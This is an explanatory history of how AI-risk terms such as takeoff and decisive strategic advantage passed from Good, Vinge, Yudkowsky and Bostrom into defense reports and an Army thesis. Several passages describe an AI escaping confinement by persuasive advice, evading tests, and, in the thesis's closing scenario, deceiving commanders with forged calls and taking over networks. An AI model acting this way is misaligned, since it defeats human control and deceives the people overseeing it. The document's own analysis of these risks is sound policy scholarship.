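# How AI Risk Vocabulary Entered Defense and National Strategy Documents

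## What recursive self-improvement, takeoff and decisive strategic advantage first meant

Recursive self-improvement, takeoff, decisive strategic advantage and superintelligence are terms from writing about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves its own design or builds better successors, which then do the same. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. Superintelligence, the endpoint of takeoff, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A decisive strategic advantage is technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. A statistician, a novelist, an economist and a handful of philosophers and bloggers developed these ideas between the 1960s and the 2010s, mostly outside government. Military analysts, legislators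 and officials now use much of the same vocabulary, sometimes with its original meaning and sometimes to describe a country rather than a machine or research project.

### Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity

The British statistician Irving John Good had worked under Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000.

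The argument in the famous paragraph rests on an undefended premise: each new machine must find the next improvement no harder, relative to its greater ability, than its predecessor found the last one. If the difficulty of improving designs grows faster than the machines' ability, the machines keep improving, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and there is no intelligence explosion. Most of the later disagreement about takeoff is about this premise.

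Good began by saying that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He raised the danger only as a condition, writing that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The paragraph mentions no rival laboratory or enemy state, and the risk it implies is that humanity as a whole loses control.

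He nonetheless worked in defense. He spent 1948 to 1959 at Britain's signals intelligence agency, moved to the Admiralty Research Laboratory, and from 1962 to 1964 consulted for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the US government. The paper grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963, and its opening note, transcribed in the blog post *Good 1964*, thanks a Mrs. Euthie Anthony of IDA for the typing. The note connects the paper to a defense institute, but it is not evidence that the institute took any interest in the idea.

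Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, next brought the argument near government. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quoted and cited Good's paragraph and drew a darker conclusion. Vinge saw several ways to reach greater-than-human intelligence: computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biology. Once such an intelligence drove progress, he argued, progress would speed up and would include creating still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He called this event the Singularity because existing models of the world would stop applying, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

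Vinge thought Good had missed the disturbing part, which was that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He also doubted that confinement would work. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given enough subjective years, he argued, the prisoner could surely devise helpful advice that would incidentally lead to escape.

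In one passage, Vinge anticipated a great deal of later policy argument. He wrote that work would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it, because the economic, military and even artistic advantage of each advance in automation is so compelling that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first. This is the logic of an arms race, except that in Vinge's account none of the competing states and firms wins, because all of them lose control.

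Vinge presented his paper at a symposium sponsored by NASA, the American space agency, according to both the paper's heading and the official proceedings. The proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), list him among four invited keynote speakers at the meeting, which the agency's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute cosponsored in Westlake, Ohio, on March 30 and 31, 1993. A volunteer group at Lewis ran the symposium so that people could discuss far-fetched ideas, and the same volume includes a proposal for colonizing the Milky Way. NASA therefore published the intelligence-explosion argument in 1993 as speculation it had invited, but did not adopt it.

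### A program that rewrites itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gave "recursive self-improvement" its sharpest definition. In late 2008, he and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts.

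Yudkowsky used "recursive self-improvement" narrowly, to mean an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a better method of storing and retrieving memories than some algorithm X. This is an ordinary engineering task unless the AI uses X for its own memory, in which case it can install the better method and start the next task with a better mind. Humans have never done this. Farming, writing and science made people vastly more productive, but their brains stayed the same. In 2008 Yudkowsky was already complaining that people stretched the term to cover human progress in general, and he insisted on a separate word for the special case. Good's version, in which machines design successor machines, is looser, and readers of official documents have to work out which version an author means.

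A savings example shows why the loop matters. Someone who holds a bond and spends the interest receives the same sum every year, so the total grows in a straight line:

y = m · t

Someone who reinvests the interest makes the rate of growth depend on the amount already there:

dy/dt = m · y, and so, starting from 1, y = e^(m·t)

The straight line has become an exponential curve, although the interest rate is the same. Yudkowsky used equations like these to explain that he distrusted extrapolation because the future would contain a feedback loop that the past had lacked. He did not believe that such equations could describe a real self-improving AI.

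Yudkowsky expected recursive self-improvement either to stop early or to accelerate rapidly. An optimizing compiler (a program that makes other programs faster) can process its own code, gain perhaps 50 percent in speed, and never improve again. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built to revise its own rules of thumb, made some useful changes to itself and then stalled. But a nuclear chain reaction dies out when each neutron releases 0.9994 further neutrons on average and grows when each releases 1.0006, and Yudkowsky thought a sufficiently able AI would cross a similar threshold. He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours. He thought a gradual rise would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole". He supported these claims by analogy, chiefly with the evolution of the human brain, where he saw no sign that improvement had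 become harder as it progressed. He conceded that such analogies were good for qualitative predictions at best.

Hanson mainly objected to the idea that the growth would be local, confined to one project that leaves everyone else behind. He imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools that in turn improve one another, keep the gains to itself, and expand suddenly once it can dominate most industries. He thought no sensible investor would believe the plan, though Douglas Engelbart's team had come close to trying it. Engelbart proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools, and in 1968 his group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because tools become powerful through thousands of small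 insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

He also listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Unequal resources widen the gap, as do early wins that make later wins easier and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Shared standards, dependence on one another's products and leaks of information narrow it. Farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier transformations, he argued, mainly because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Their main disagreement was whether recursivity is high enough for a project's own gains to outpace the leaks that help its competitors catch up.

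The Engelbart case is only one failure, and Yudkowsky could fairly reply that it didn't involve rewriting minds. But Hanson's list is still a useful way to frame the question, and a government can act on several of its items, such as leaks, legal barriers to sharing and antitrust.

In a 2013 technical report, Yudkowsky returned to Good's paragraph and restated the problem as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a mind gains from the thinking it puts into improving itself. Most people know this question in the form that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it.

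### Bostrom's model of takeoff

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Its fourth chapter, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarizes, puts the speed of takeoff into one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort spent making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Before AI reaches human level, people supply nearly all of the effort. At a point Bostrom called "crossover", the system itself begins to supply most of it, and the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement begins.

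A simple way of filling in the equation shows what the loop does. Let I stand for the system's intelligence, P for a constant amount of outside effort, c · I for the effort the system contributes, and R for recalcitrance:

dI/dt = (P + c · I) / R

Crossover comes when c · I equals P. If R is constant, growth is close to linear well before crossover and exponential well after it. Other outcomes are possible if R changes with intelligence. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth after crossover becomes linear again, and there is no explosion. If it falls as intelligence rises, the curve can reach infinity in a finite time, which means that the model has broken down and some physical limit must take over.

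Bostrom sorted the possible outcomes by how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The distinction was practical, because a fast takeoff would leave no time to negotiate a treaty or pass a law. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not exclude a slow one. He reasoned that recalcitrance might be low near human level because a project could buy far more hardware, let its system read what civilization has already written, or find a last missing insight when everything else was ready. Meanwhile, optimization power would increase as success attracted money and attention.

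The guide disputes the argument at a step before crossover, questioning why one project would be likely to soon supply most of its own inputs. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster. If employees spend about 0.5 percent of their working time on searches, the company saves 0.05 percent of their working time, and its next improvement arrives only very slightly sooner. A comment below the guide adds that easy gains such as reading the internet would probably be used up on the way to human level. The comment was right about reading the internet, because developers have trained language models on vast amounts of internet text from the start, so that gain will not arrive suddenly later. The same reasoning does not cover automated research, and the crossover model cannot be used to determine how near crossover is.

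### Decisive strategic advantage and its holder

Bostrom's fifth chapter covers decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion of the chapter opened by KatjaGrace (2014), includes a comment from a participant who gives Bostrom's definition of the term as a lead, in technology and in other respects, that is "sufficient for complete world domination". This bar is so high that neither an army that can win any battle it is likely to fight nor a country that leads every technology index meets it. The definition describes an ability, which the holder might never use. It also excludes some disasters, such as an AI system destroying civilization and itself in the same attack, because the system would not have dominated the world.

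How much capability a decisive strategic advantage requires also depends on the opposition. According to the glossary entry in EA Forum (2020), technology sufficient for world domination in the year 1000 might be insufficient today. The entry calls the holder "an agent", which leaves open who or what that agent is, the question that matters most for politics.

The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could be an AI system or the project that built it. Bostrom's concern was whether one project would get far enough ahead of all the others to dictate the future. The people in that project hold the advantage if they can direct their AI, and the danger is then what they might do with it. If they cannot, the AI holds the advantage and the danger is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system. A government may run the project, so the original idea allows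 for a state as the holder. But naming a state as the holder and assuming that it will stay in control of the AI changes the idea.

The historical parallels in the 2014 discussion show how easily the assumed holder of a decisive advantage shifts, even though an advantage that is decisive for a state need not be decisive for a laboratory. One participant, Joshua Fox, cited the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men with better technology overthrew empires. Others objected that disease had contributed greatly to the conquests and that large numbers of local rebels had joined the invaders. Years later Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, replied that an AI might have allies too, and that its rise could look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. Fox's other example was the atomic bomb, which might have let the United States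 dominate the world had it attacked Soviet cities at once. A critic pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from enormous losses of territory and industry in 1941 and 1942. KatjaGrace allowed that the United States might have managed it, but doubted that any small group within the bomb project could have.

### What a six-month lead is worth

An example joins the three ideas. Two projects follow the same path, one of them six months behind the other. Call the doubling time of their capability d and the lead L. The leader's capability, divided by the follower's, is then

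ratio = 2^(L/d)

If capability doubles every 12 months, a project with a six-month lead is 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes it 2^6, or 64, times as capable.

| Doubling time | Ratio given by a six-month lead | Lead needed for a ratio of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 13.3 years |
| 6 months | 2 | 6.6 years |
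| 3 months | 4 | 3.3 years |
| 1 month | 64 | 13.3 months |

Now suppose the leader's AI becomes good enough to speed up its own improvement, and the doubling time falls from a year to a month. The follower reaches the same threshold six months later. By then the leader has doubled six times, and its lead has grown from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 64. Recursive self-improvement shortens the doubling time, takeoff is the period when this happens, and a decisive strategic advantage is what the leader may have at the end.

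The arithmetic assumes steady exponential growth on either side of the threshold, identical paths for the two projects, and no copying or theft. If capability doubles monthly but the follower can steal each new system within a month, the effective lead is one month and the ratio is 2, not 64. If growth levels off at some ceiling, the follower eventually reaches it too and the ratio falls toward 1. If doubling times keep shrinking, the same six-month lead gives a ratio well above 64. It is also unclear what exactly doubles, because there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

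A ratio of 64 would not amount to world domination either. One estimate in the discussion under KatjaGrace's post was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, noted there that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant thought the bar too high, because overpowering the main armies might be enough. A major power that already has a large share of the world's wealth and weapons would need a far smaller multiple than a start-up, which may be one reason the idea appeals to planners who think about states.

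Christiano was skeptical for another reason. He suggested that a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start taking everyone else's. He saw one way a small company might leap ahead. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a firm with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. Without such rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

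### Slow takeoff, redefined

Christiano returned to the subject in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he revisited some of Hanson's arguments, added new ones, and succeeded Hanson as the leading gradualist. He measured takeoff by the output of the world economy rather than the intelligence of a machine. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

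"Slow" in this sense is still very fast. At 3 percent annual growth, output takes more than 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. A takeoff that Christiano called slow could be over within a few years, which would make it moderate on Bostrom's scale. An official who mentions a "slow takeoff" without defining it might therefore mean a century of adjustment or less than a decade of upheaval. Christiano's measure has the advantage that statisticians already collect it, but output could lag behind capability if an AI system were powerful before anyone put it to commercial use.

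In the August 2019 post "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage", Kokotajlo argued that one contestant could pull decisively ahead even in a gradual takeoff, which many readers had inferred would keep the contestants roughly level. He accepted the gradualists' picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. Progress in the original Industrial Revolution was continuous and many countries shared in it, yet a country thirty years ahead in weapons and industry could still overpower one that lagged. At ten to a hundred times the speed, the equivalent lead would be between three years and about four months, and gaps of that length between competing projects are easy to imagine.

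Gradual change gives rivals time to copy, form alliances and regulate, which weakens the argument that a slow takeoff can still produce a decisive advantage but does not defeat it. Whether a lead lasts depends on how well the leader keeps its secrets and how soon others see what is happening, and both are matters of policy as much as technology. By 2019, a writer could believe in a slow takeoff and still fear that one party would come to dominate, so the use of "decisive advantage" in a document does not necessarily imply a belief in an overnight explosion.

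### Telling a borrowing from a coincidence

Citations are the best evidence of how much of this reached government, and how. Vinge quoted Good and gave the reference, so that link is documented. But statutes and presidential orders seldom cite scholarly sources, so a missing citation proves little about where their ideas came from.

A matching definition is the next best evidence. If an official text defines its term as an advantage sufficient for world domination, or as AI systems designing their own successors, it probably drew on this literature, directly or at second hand. A shared author or witness, someone who wrote about takeoff and later drafted a report or testified to a committee, shows only that an idea could have reached the official text. A distinctive phrase is also evidence, and the rarer the phrase, the stronger the evidence. "Intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement"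 are unusual enough to suggest a link to Good and Yudkowsky, though the link may run through a newspaper.

"Decisive advantage" and "take-off" are much weaker clues because soldiers already used "decisive advantage" for an edge large enough to settle a battle or a war, and economists already used "take-off" for the start of sustained growth. If an official document shares only one of these terms with writers on AI, that shows only that a connection is possible. A connection becomes likely if the document also defines the term as they do, or if its author is known to have read Bostrom.

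## First appearances in defense writing, 2016 to 2022

In 2016 two groups of government advisers, one for the White House and one for the Pentagon, considered whether machines might one day match or surpass people at intellectual work in general. Both had heard warnings about this possibility but concluded that the government did not need to do much about it yet.

### The White House report of 2016

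The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on October 12, 2016. The subcommittee that drafted the report had members from the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Security Agency. In the cover letter, John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, wrote that machines were very unlikely to show broad intelligence "comparable to or exceeding that of humans" within 20 years.

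The main text covered the subject in more detail than the letter did. It described the intelligence explosion by name, in much the same sense as Good, and the fear that people might lose control of their future or even die out. But the council concluded that distant worries about "super-intelligent General AI" should have "little impact on current policy", a sentence that Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) quoted on the day of release.

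The council reasoned that the government should do nearly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It should work on the safety, security and privacy problems of existing systems and pay for research on later ones. This argument can hold even if superintelligence is likely, but it depends on there being plenty of time and on every measure worth taking early being worthwhile even if the fears are unfounded. Two counterexamples are a treaty against self-improving systems and a limit on the computing power that one project may use, which would be worth adopting early only if the fears were justified. The council did want the government to follow AI progress around the world for early warning of important changes.

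In this account, as in Good and Vinge, humanity is the party that might lose control. The phrase "intelligence explosion" is rare enough that a link to Good is likely, though the drafters could have found it in many later books and articles.

### What the Pentagon asked JASON

JASON is a group of independent scientists, most of them academics, who have advised the US government on defense since 1960. The group wrote *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) at the request of the assistant secretary of defense for research and engineering. It heard briefings in June and July 2016 and delivered the study in January 2017.

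An appendix reprints the request, which shows why the Pentagon was interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI). The sponsors wrote that military robots worked reasonably well in structured settings and on narrow tasks, but adapted poorly to the open and uncertain environments that matter most in war. To build versatile machines, they argued, the department had to develop a science of general intelligence. Three of their four questions were about progress toward that goal. In the fourth, they cited an open letter on AI that prominent scientists had signed in January 2015, and asked whether anyone could verify such machines and keep them under control. This part of the Pentagon therefore first considered AGI mainly as a possible way to make robots more adaptable, and only secondarily as a danger.

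JASON defined AGI as the pursuit of machines able to "perform any intellectual task that a human being can", including machines that can sustain long-term goals and intent. It cited Wikipedia for the quoted words. For the claim that AI might be dangerous, it cited a newspaper article and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The passage does not refer to Good, Vinge or Bostrom, so the idea had come to JASON through the press and Wikipedia.

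The last briefer listed in the study by JASON, a group that advises the Pentagon, was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell, who spoke on the prospects for general intelligence, had been warning for some time that highly capable AI would be difficult to control. He was a leading exponent of this concern, but the study did not adopt it. JASON thanked the briefers for shaping its perspective and added that they were not responsible for its findings.

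### "At best uninformed"

JASON wrote that the claimed existential threats from AI seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists, and the rest of the chapter leaves little doubt that JASON agreed. It argued that the warnings came from predictions about AGI, a small research area with far more publicity than results. The rapid progress was in deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large datasets. Deep learning had revolutionized image and speech recognition, but JASON saw no sign of a corresponding revolution in AGI and expected deep learning to affect AGI only modestly. It also quoted a panel of prominent AI researchers, who had found no machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and thought it unlikely that anyone would develop them soon.

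JASON drew its main evidence from the history of games. In 1997, after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, a *New York Times* article suggested that a computer victory over a human Go champion would show that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. Google's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, but JASON pointed out that it had done so without any breakthrough in general cognition. The program combined neural networks with massive search and trial-and-error learning.

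The example shows that people are bad at saying in advance which tasks need general intelligence. But JASON itself found that successes in AI kept shifting the boundary between AI and AGI and would continue to do so. If researchers reclassify every task as narrow once a machine can do it, no list of solved tasks can count as progress toward AGI, so the absence of visible progress is weak evidence that AGI is far away.

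One passage was more farsighted than the verdict. JASON printed a street scene of a person playing the accordion and noted that no existing system could discuss whether a passerby would put money in the musician's tip bag. It added that deep learning might do so plausibly with enough data on human behavior. Developers have since done roughly this by training general-purpose models, which are deep neural networks, on vast amounts of text and images. These models can answer such a question, write software and work through long tasks in many subjects.

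The technology that JASON expected to matter only modestly for AGI became the main route toward it. This removes JASON's main reason for dismissing the existential warnings, which was that the fast-moving part of the field was not leading to AGI. The warnings could still be wrong, because a capable system might be controllable.

### Autonomous weapons and general intelligence

JASON also distinguished two meanings of "autonomy" that the public, and sometimes the Pentagon, confused. One is freedom of will or action, the ability to set one's own goals. The other is following complicated rules in response to complicated sensor readings, which is closer to "automatic". Weapons had autonomy only in the second sense. The group's examples included the X-47B, an unmanned jet that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier, and the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot that could demand a password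 and shoot anyone who failed to give it. JASON insisted that such machines were not even a small step toward AGI.

JASON's distinction between the two meanings is still useful. A sentry robot can shoot a friendly soldier without pursuing a goal of its own, and better testing may prevent the next accident. A general system that pursues a goal its operators did not intend may instead work around the tests. But many current AI agents fall between the two meanings, because people give them a goal and they choose the intermediate steps.

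JASON's 2017 study linked AI, but not AGI, to strategic advantage. The Pentagon was then pursuing a "Third Offset Strategy" (the first two offsets were nuclear weapons and precision-guided munitions) to gain what JASON called a "unique, asymmetric advantage over near-peer adversaries". The strategy included faster-than-human reactions, joint decision-making by people and machines, and networked weapons, all of which needed AI but not advances in AGI. JASON treated superhuman machines as a distraction and advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI modest and to put more into AI that augments human performance.

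### A Dutch study takes superintelligence seriously

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs, 2017), a European study from the same year, reached a different conclusion. It was written for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank. It also had defense funding, from the Dutch Ministry of Defense, but the views were the authors' own.

"Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense" divides AI into three levels. Narrow AI equals or exceeds human intelligence at specific tasks, general AI covers the full range of human performance, and superintelligence exceeds human intelligence "across any task". Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is similar, but it requires a great margin over humans and allows exceptions with the word "virtually". The paper reports that most experts expected general AI by the middle of the century and superintelligence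 fairly soon afterward.

Defense ministries plan far ahead, partly because ships and aircraft last for decades. De Spiegeleire and his colleagues observed that long-term defense planning already extended to the middle of the century. They made a grid of the three levels of AI and four layers of defense, which ranged from the armed forces to society as a whole. Most military work on AI belonged in one corner, where narrow AI helps existing forces do existing jobs. For the opposite corner, which paired superintelligence with society as a whole, they called for a fundamental rethink of defense.

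The study's argument began with evolution. Humans are slower and weaker than many animals but came to dominate the planet, which the study attributed to intelligence. A more intelligent machine might therefore displace humans. But the study also stressed that Neanderthals had larger brains than *Homo sapiens*, who won through culture and cooperation among strangers. On that account, intelligence alone would not be enough for a single machine to displace humans. The machine would also have to cooperate, perhaps with copies of itself or with human allies.

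The Hague paper described the human species as the party at risk. It raised the possibility of governments joining together "behind the flag of homo sapiens" to address the control problem while still building up their own AI, and suggested that small and medium-sized countries could take the lead. It ended by recommending that defense organizations start thinking about superintelligence and talk to the people already studying it, which might also open a channel to China and Russia.

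The study draws on earlier writing about AI risk. An appendix reprints the Asilomar principles, which researchers drew up at a 2017 conference on beneficial AI. The study also includes a diagram of an intelligence explosion and lists "X-risk", short for existential risk, among its acronyms.

JASON disagreed with De Spiegeleire and colleagues more about planning than about machines. JASON had to say which basic research the Pentagon should fund, and it judged AGI by current results. De Spiegeleire and colleagues, writing in The Hague, had to say what a small country's armed forces should prepare for over several decades, and even a disputed forecast was relevant to that. American planners also buy ships that last for decades, so they too could have asked what to prepare for over that period.

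### From general AI to a national lead

Over the next few years, official and semiofficial American writing focused more on keeping ahead of China than on the arrival of AGI. In a 2018 report on AI and national security, the Congressional Research Service told members of Congress that general AI was probably many decades away. The report concentrated on narrow AI, which the military was already using.

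Also in 2018, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked whether a country could lock in a lead in AI. A lasting lead is one component of a decisive strategic advantage, but it need not be large enough for world domination, and it can come from data, talent or factories without any machine improving itself. Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated a similar question about projects rather than countries, namely whether a leader's gains help it make further gains faster than its knowledge leaks to others. The two discussions may be connected, but economists and military planners had also long asked whether the first to adopt a technology keeps its advantage.

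The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, made the U.S. lead in AI a national goal. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, who had promoted the Third Offset Strategy while deputy secretary of defense. In its final report in March 2021, the commission warned that China could surpass the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade. It urged the government to keep the country at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

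Officials can measure a lead of two chip generations and defend it with subsidies and export controls. Such a lead is far less than a decisive strategic advantage, and its holder is explicitly a state. Work's career suggests that the commission's race between countries has a closer source in the Pentagon's own search for technological offsets, though a reader who knew only Bostrom might see his race between projects in it.

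### A major's thesis

Kyle Hopkins, a US Army major, thought that the defense community had neglected superintelligence. In his master's thesis, *Singularity Race*, he asked how an adversary could use artificial superintelligence to replace the United States as the dominant world power. The Army's Command and General Staff College in Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, accepted the thesis on June 10, 2022. According to its approval page, the opinions are the student author's own and may differ from those of the college or any other government agency, so the thesis is evidence of what an officer could read and argue in 2022, not of Army policy.

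Hopkins wrote that defense authors had written a great deal about AI but left a "notable gap" on superintelligence. That was broadly fair for American defense writing, since JASON had studied AGI and recommended only a small investment in it. It was less true elsewhere, as the Hague study shows. His bibliography omits both studies, the 2016 White House report, and the National Security Commission's report. He drew his account of superintelligence largely from civilian literature, including work by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, and his footnotes show where each idea came from.

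| Writer cited | What Hopkins took | How he used it |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | The passage on the intelligence explosion | To explain why the first superintelligence would rapidly outgrow humans |
| Vinge, 1993 | The prediction of superhuman intelligence and a singularity | To make the singularity the adversary's final objective |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | The claim that problems are hard only relative to a level of intelligence | To argue that whoever controls a superintelligence gains an asymmetric advantage |
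| Kurzweil, 2005 | The idea of double exponential growth | To explain why a competitor might never catch up |
| Bostrom, 2014 | The definition of superintelligence and a survey of control methods | To define the weapon, and to support an assumption that control is possible |

Hopkins copied the definition word for word from Bostrom's book, so the borrowing is clear despite a few errors elsewhere. He calls Vinge a statistician, which was Good's profession, and part of the literature review gives Bostrom's name as "Bosner", although the footnotes have it right.

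Hopkins combined these ideas with a theory from military history. The historians Williamson Murray and MacGregor Knox had identified five military revolutions in the West, from the creation of the modern state to nuclear weapons. In Hopkins's summary, each gave the first adopters an asymmetric advantage, but often only until others copied them. He proposed superintelligence as the next revolution, but he also described the singularity as a finish line, after which no competitor could catch up. His argument about American decline uses both the temporary advantage described in the military theory and the permanent one described in the AI literature.

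### The dates

Hopkins assumed that someone would develop AGI by 2035 and that it would become superintelligent by 2040. He chose dates from the early end of the forecasts because he was studying risk. A survey of AI experts by Vincent Müller and Bostrom had pointed to AGI between 2040 and 2050, and an estimate by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, had a median of 2052. In a 2020 project, students at the Army War College had expected AGI by 2030. Hopkins also cited the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland, who argued that AGI would never arrive because computers lack the tacit knowledge that people gain from experience.

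A five-year passage from AGI to superintelligence would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. Hopkins set his scenario after superintelligence arrives but before the intelligence explosion and the singularity, reasoning that nobody can plan for what follows. This was a sensible limit for a military study. It also means that runaway growth, the most extreme part of Good's argument, motivates the thesis but takes place after the scenario ends.

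### Assuming control

Hopkins assumed that a superintelligence would be controllable, would have no drives of its own, and would function "as an extension of its controlling agent's will". This assumption changes the subject more than any of his others, and he listed it in his first chapter among those that limited the study.

Hopkins knew the objections. His literature review covers the control problem and follows Bostrom in dividing the possible solutions into two kinds. The first limits what the system can do. Its makers might confine it to a box without access to the outside world, keep it less intelligent than it could be, or install tripwires that shut it off if it behaves harmfully. Hopkins thought these methods somewhat self-defeating, since there is little point in building a powerful intelligence and then crippling it. The second kind shapes the system's goals, for instance by building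 in values or by training it in human ethics before it becomes superintelligent. He preferred this approach but did not claim that anyone had made it work, and he wrote that planners had to allow for a system with drives of its own. Because the question of control was so uncertain, he assumed an answer to it.

Hopkins quoted Good's condition that the machine be docile and assumed the machine would meet it. He cited Vinge for the singularity but treated the machine as a tool, although Vinge had said it would never be one.

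Hopkins keeps Bostrom's definition of superintelligence but treats the machine as having no will of its own, which removes the problem that most concerned Bostrom. All the danger then comes from whoever commands the machine. The questions that follow are familiar to any staff officer: who will get the weapon first, what it can do, and which American weaknesses it would exploit. Bostrom had also allowed for this danger, in which a project's members control their AI and use it to dominate everyone else. Hopkins takes up only that possibility and leaves the danger of an AI with its own will for others to study.

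This choice is reasonable in some ways, since a thesis has to limit its scope and a staff college can teach officers more about enemy plans than about the goals of software. But it does not fit well with Hopkins's statement that he chose the assumptions with the potential to create the greatest risk. An uncontrollable superintelligence could defeat both the United States and the adversary that built it, which is surely worse for everyone than a controllable one. His rule makes sense only if "risk" means the risk that a rival will displace the United States.

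### Self-improvement and the end of parity

Hopkins treated self-improvement as one of the most basic abilities of a superintelligence. The system would need only to be good at solving new and complex problems and to understand computer science better than humans do. It could then add hardware, optimize its own code and invent new methods. His concept is broader than Yudkowsky's strict sense, in which an AI rewrites its own cognitive algorithms, because it also includes adding hardware and designing whole organizations of subordinate AIs.

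During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other, which deterred both. Hopkins doubted that rival superintelligences could produce the same stability, because the system that had been improving itself for longer would keep getting further ahead. If the gap became large enough, the weaker system could no longer achieve anything the stronger one opposed.

The argument depends on how capability grows. With ordinary exponential growth, a fixed lead in time always gives the same ratio of capability. Hopkins, following Kurzweil, expected double exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. A simple example, with t in years, is

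capability = 2^(2^t)

Suppose one system is a year ahead of another. When the follower reaches t = 1, its capability is 4 and the leader's is 16, a ratio of 4. A year later the values are 16 and 256, a ratio of 16. After another year they are 256 and 65,536, a ratio of 256. The leader stays one year ahead, but the ratio between their capabilities grows every year.

Hopkins recognized a limit on this process. A superintelligence would have to test its ideas in the physical world, build what it invented and sometimes fail at the first attempt. This takes materials and facilities, so a rival that started slightly later but had more resources might close the gap. That possibility makes factories and energy as relevant as a head start and weakens the claim that the first to develop superintelligence must win.

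Hopkins's conclusion about deterrence requires that the stronger AI be able to disable or deceive the people and networks that control an opponent's nuclear missiles. Otherwise, a country with a weaker AI could still deter an attack if enough of its missiles would survive to do unacceptable damage. Hopkins assumed roughly this ability. His superintelligence can take over almost any computer network and imitate any commander's voice and face, and most of the more advanced powers in the thesis depend on or benefit from network access.

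### Operation Daedalus

The thesis includes a short story that shows the capabilities in use. In 2036 protesters burn down the laboratory of a California researcher who is close to building AGI, his backups vanish, and the police arrest him based on fabricated photographs. Two years later a newspaper discovers that it has published hundreds of articles that nobody on its staff wrote. In April 2040 a Chinese general and an American admiral each receive a fake call in which a trusted superior appears to order them to prepare for an attack by the other side, and the calls start a war. That November an app directs American insurgents to seize government buildings while most of the armed forces are abroad.

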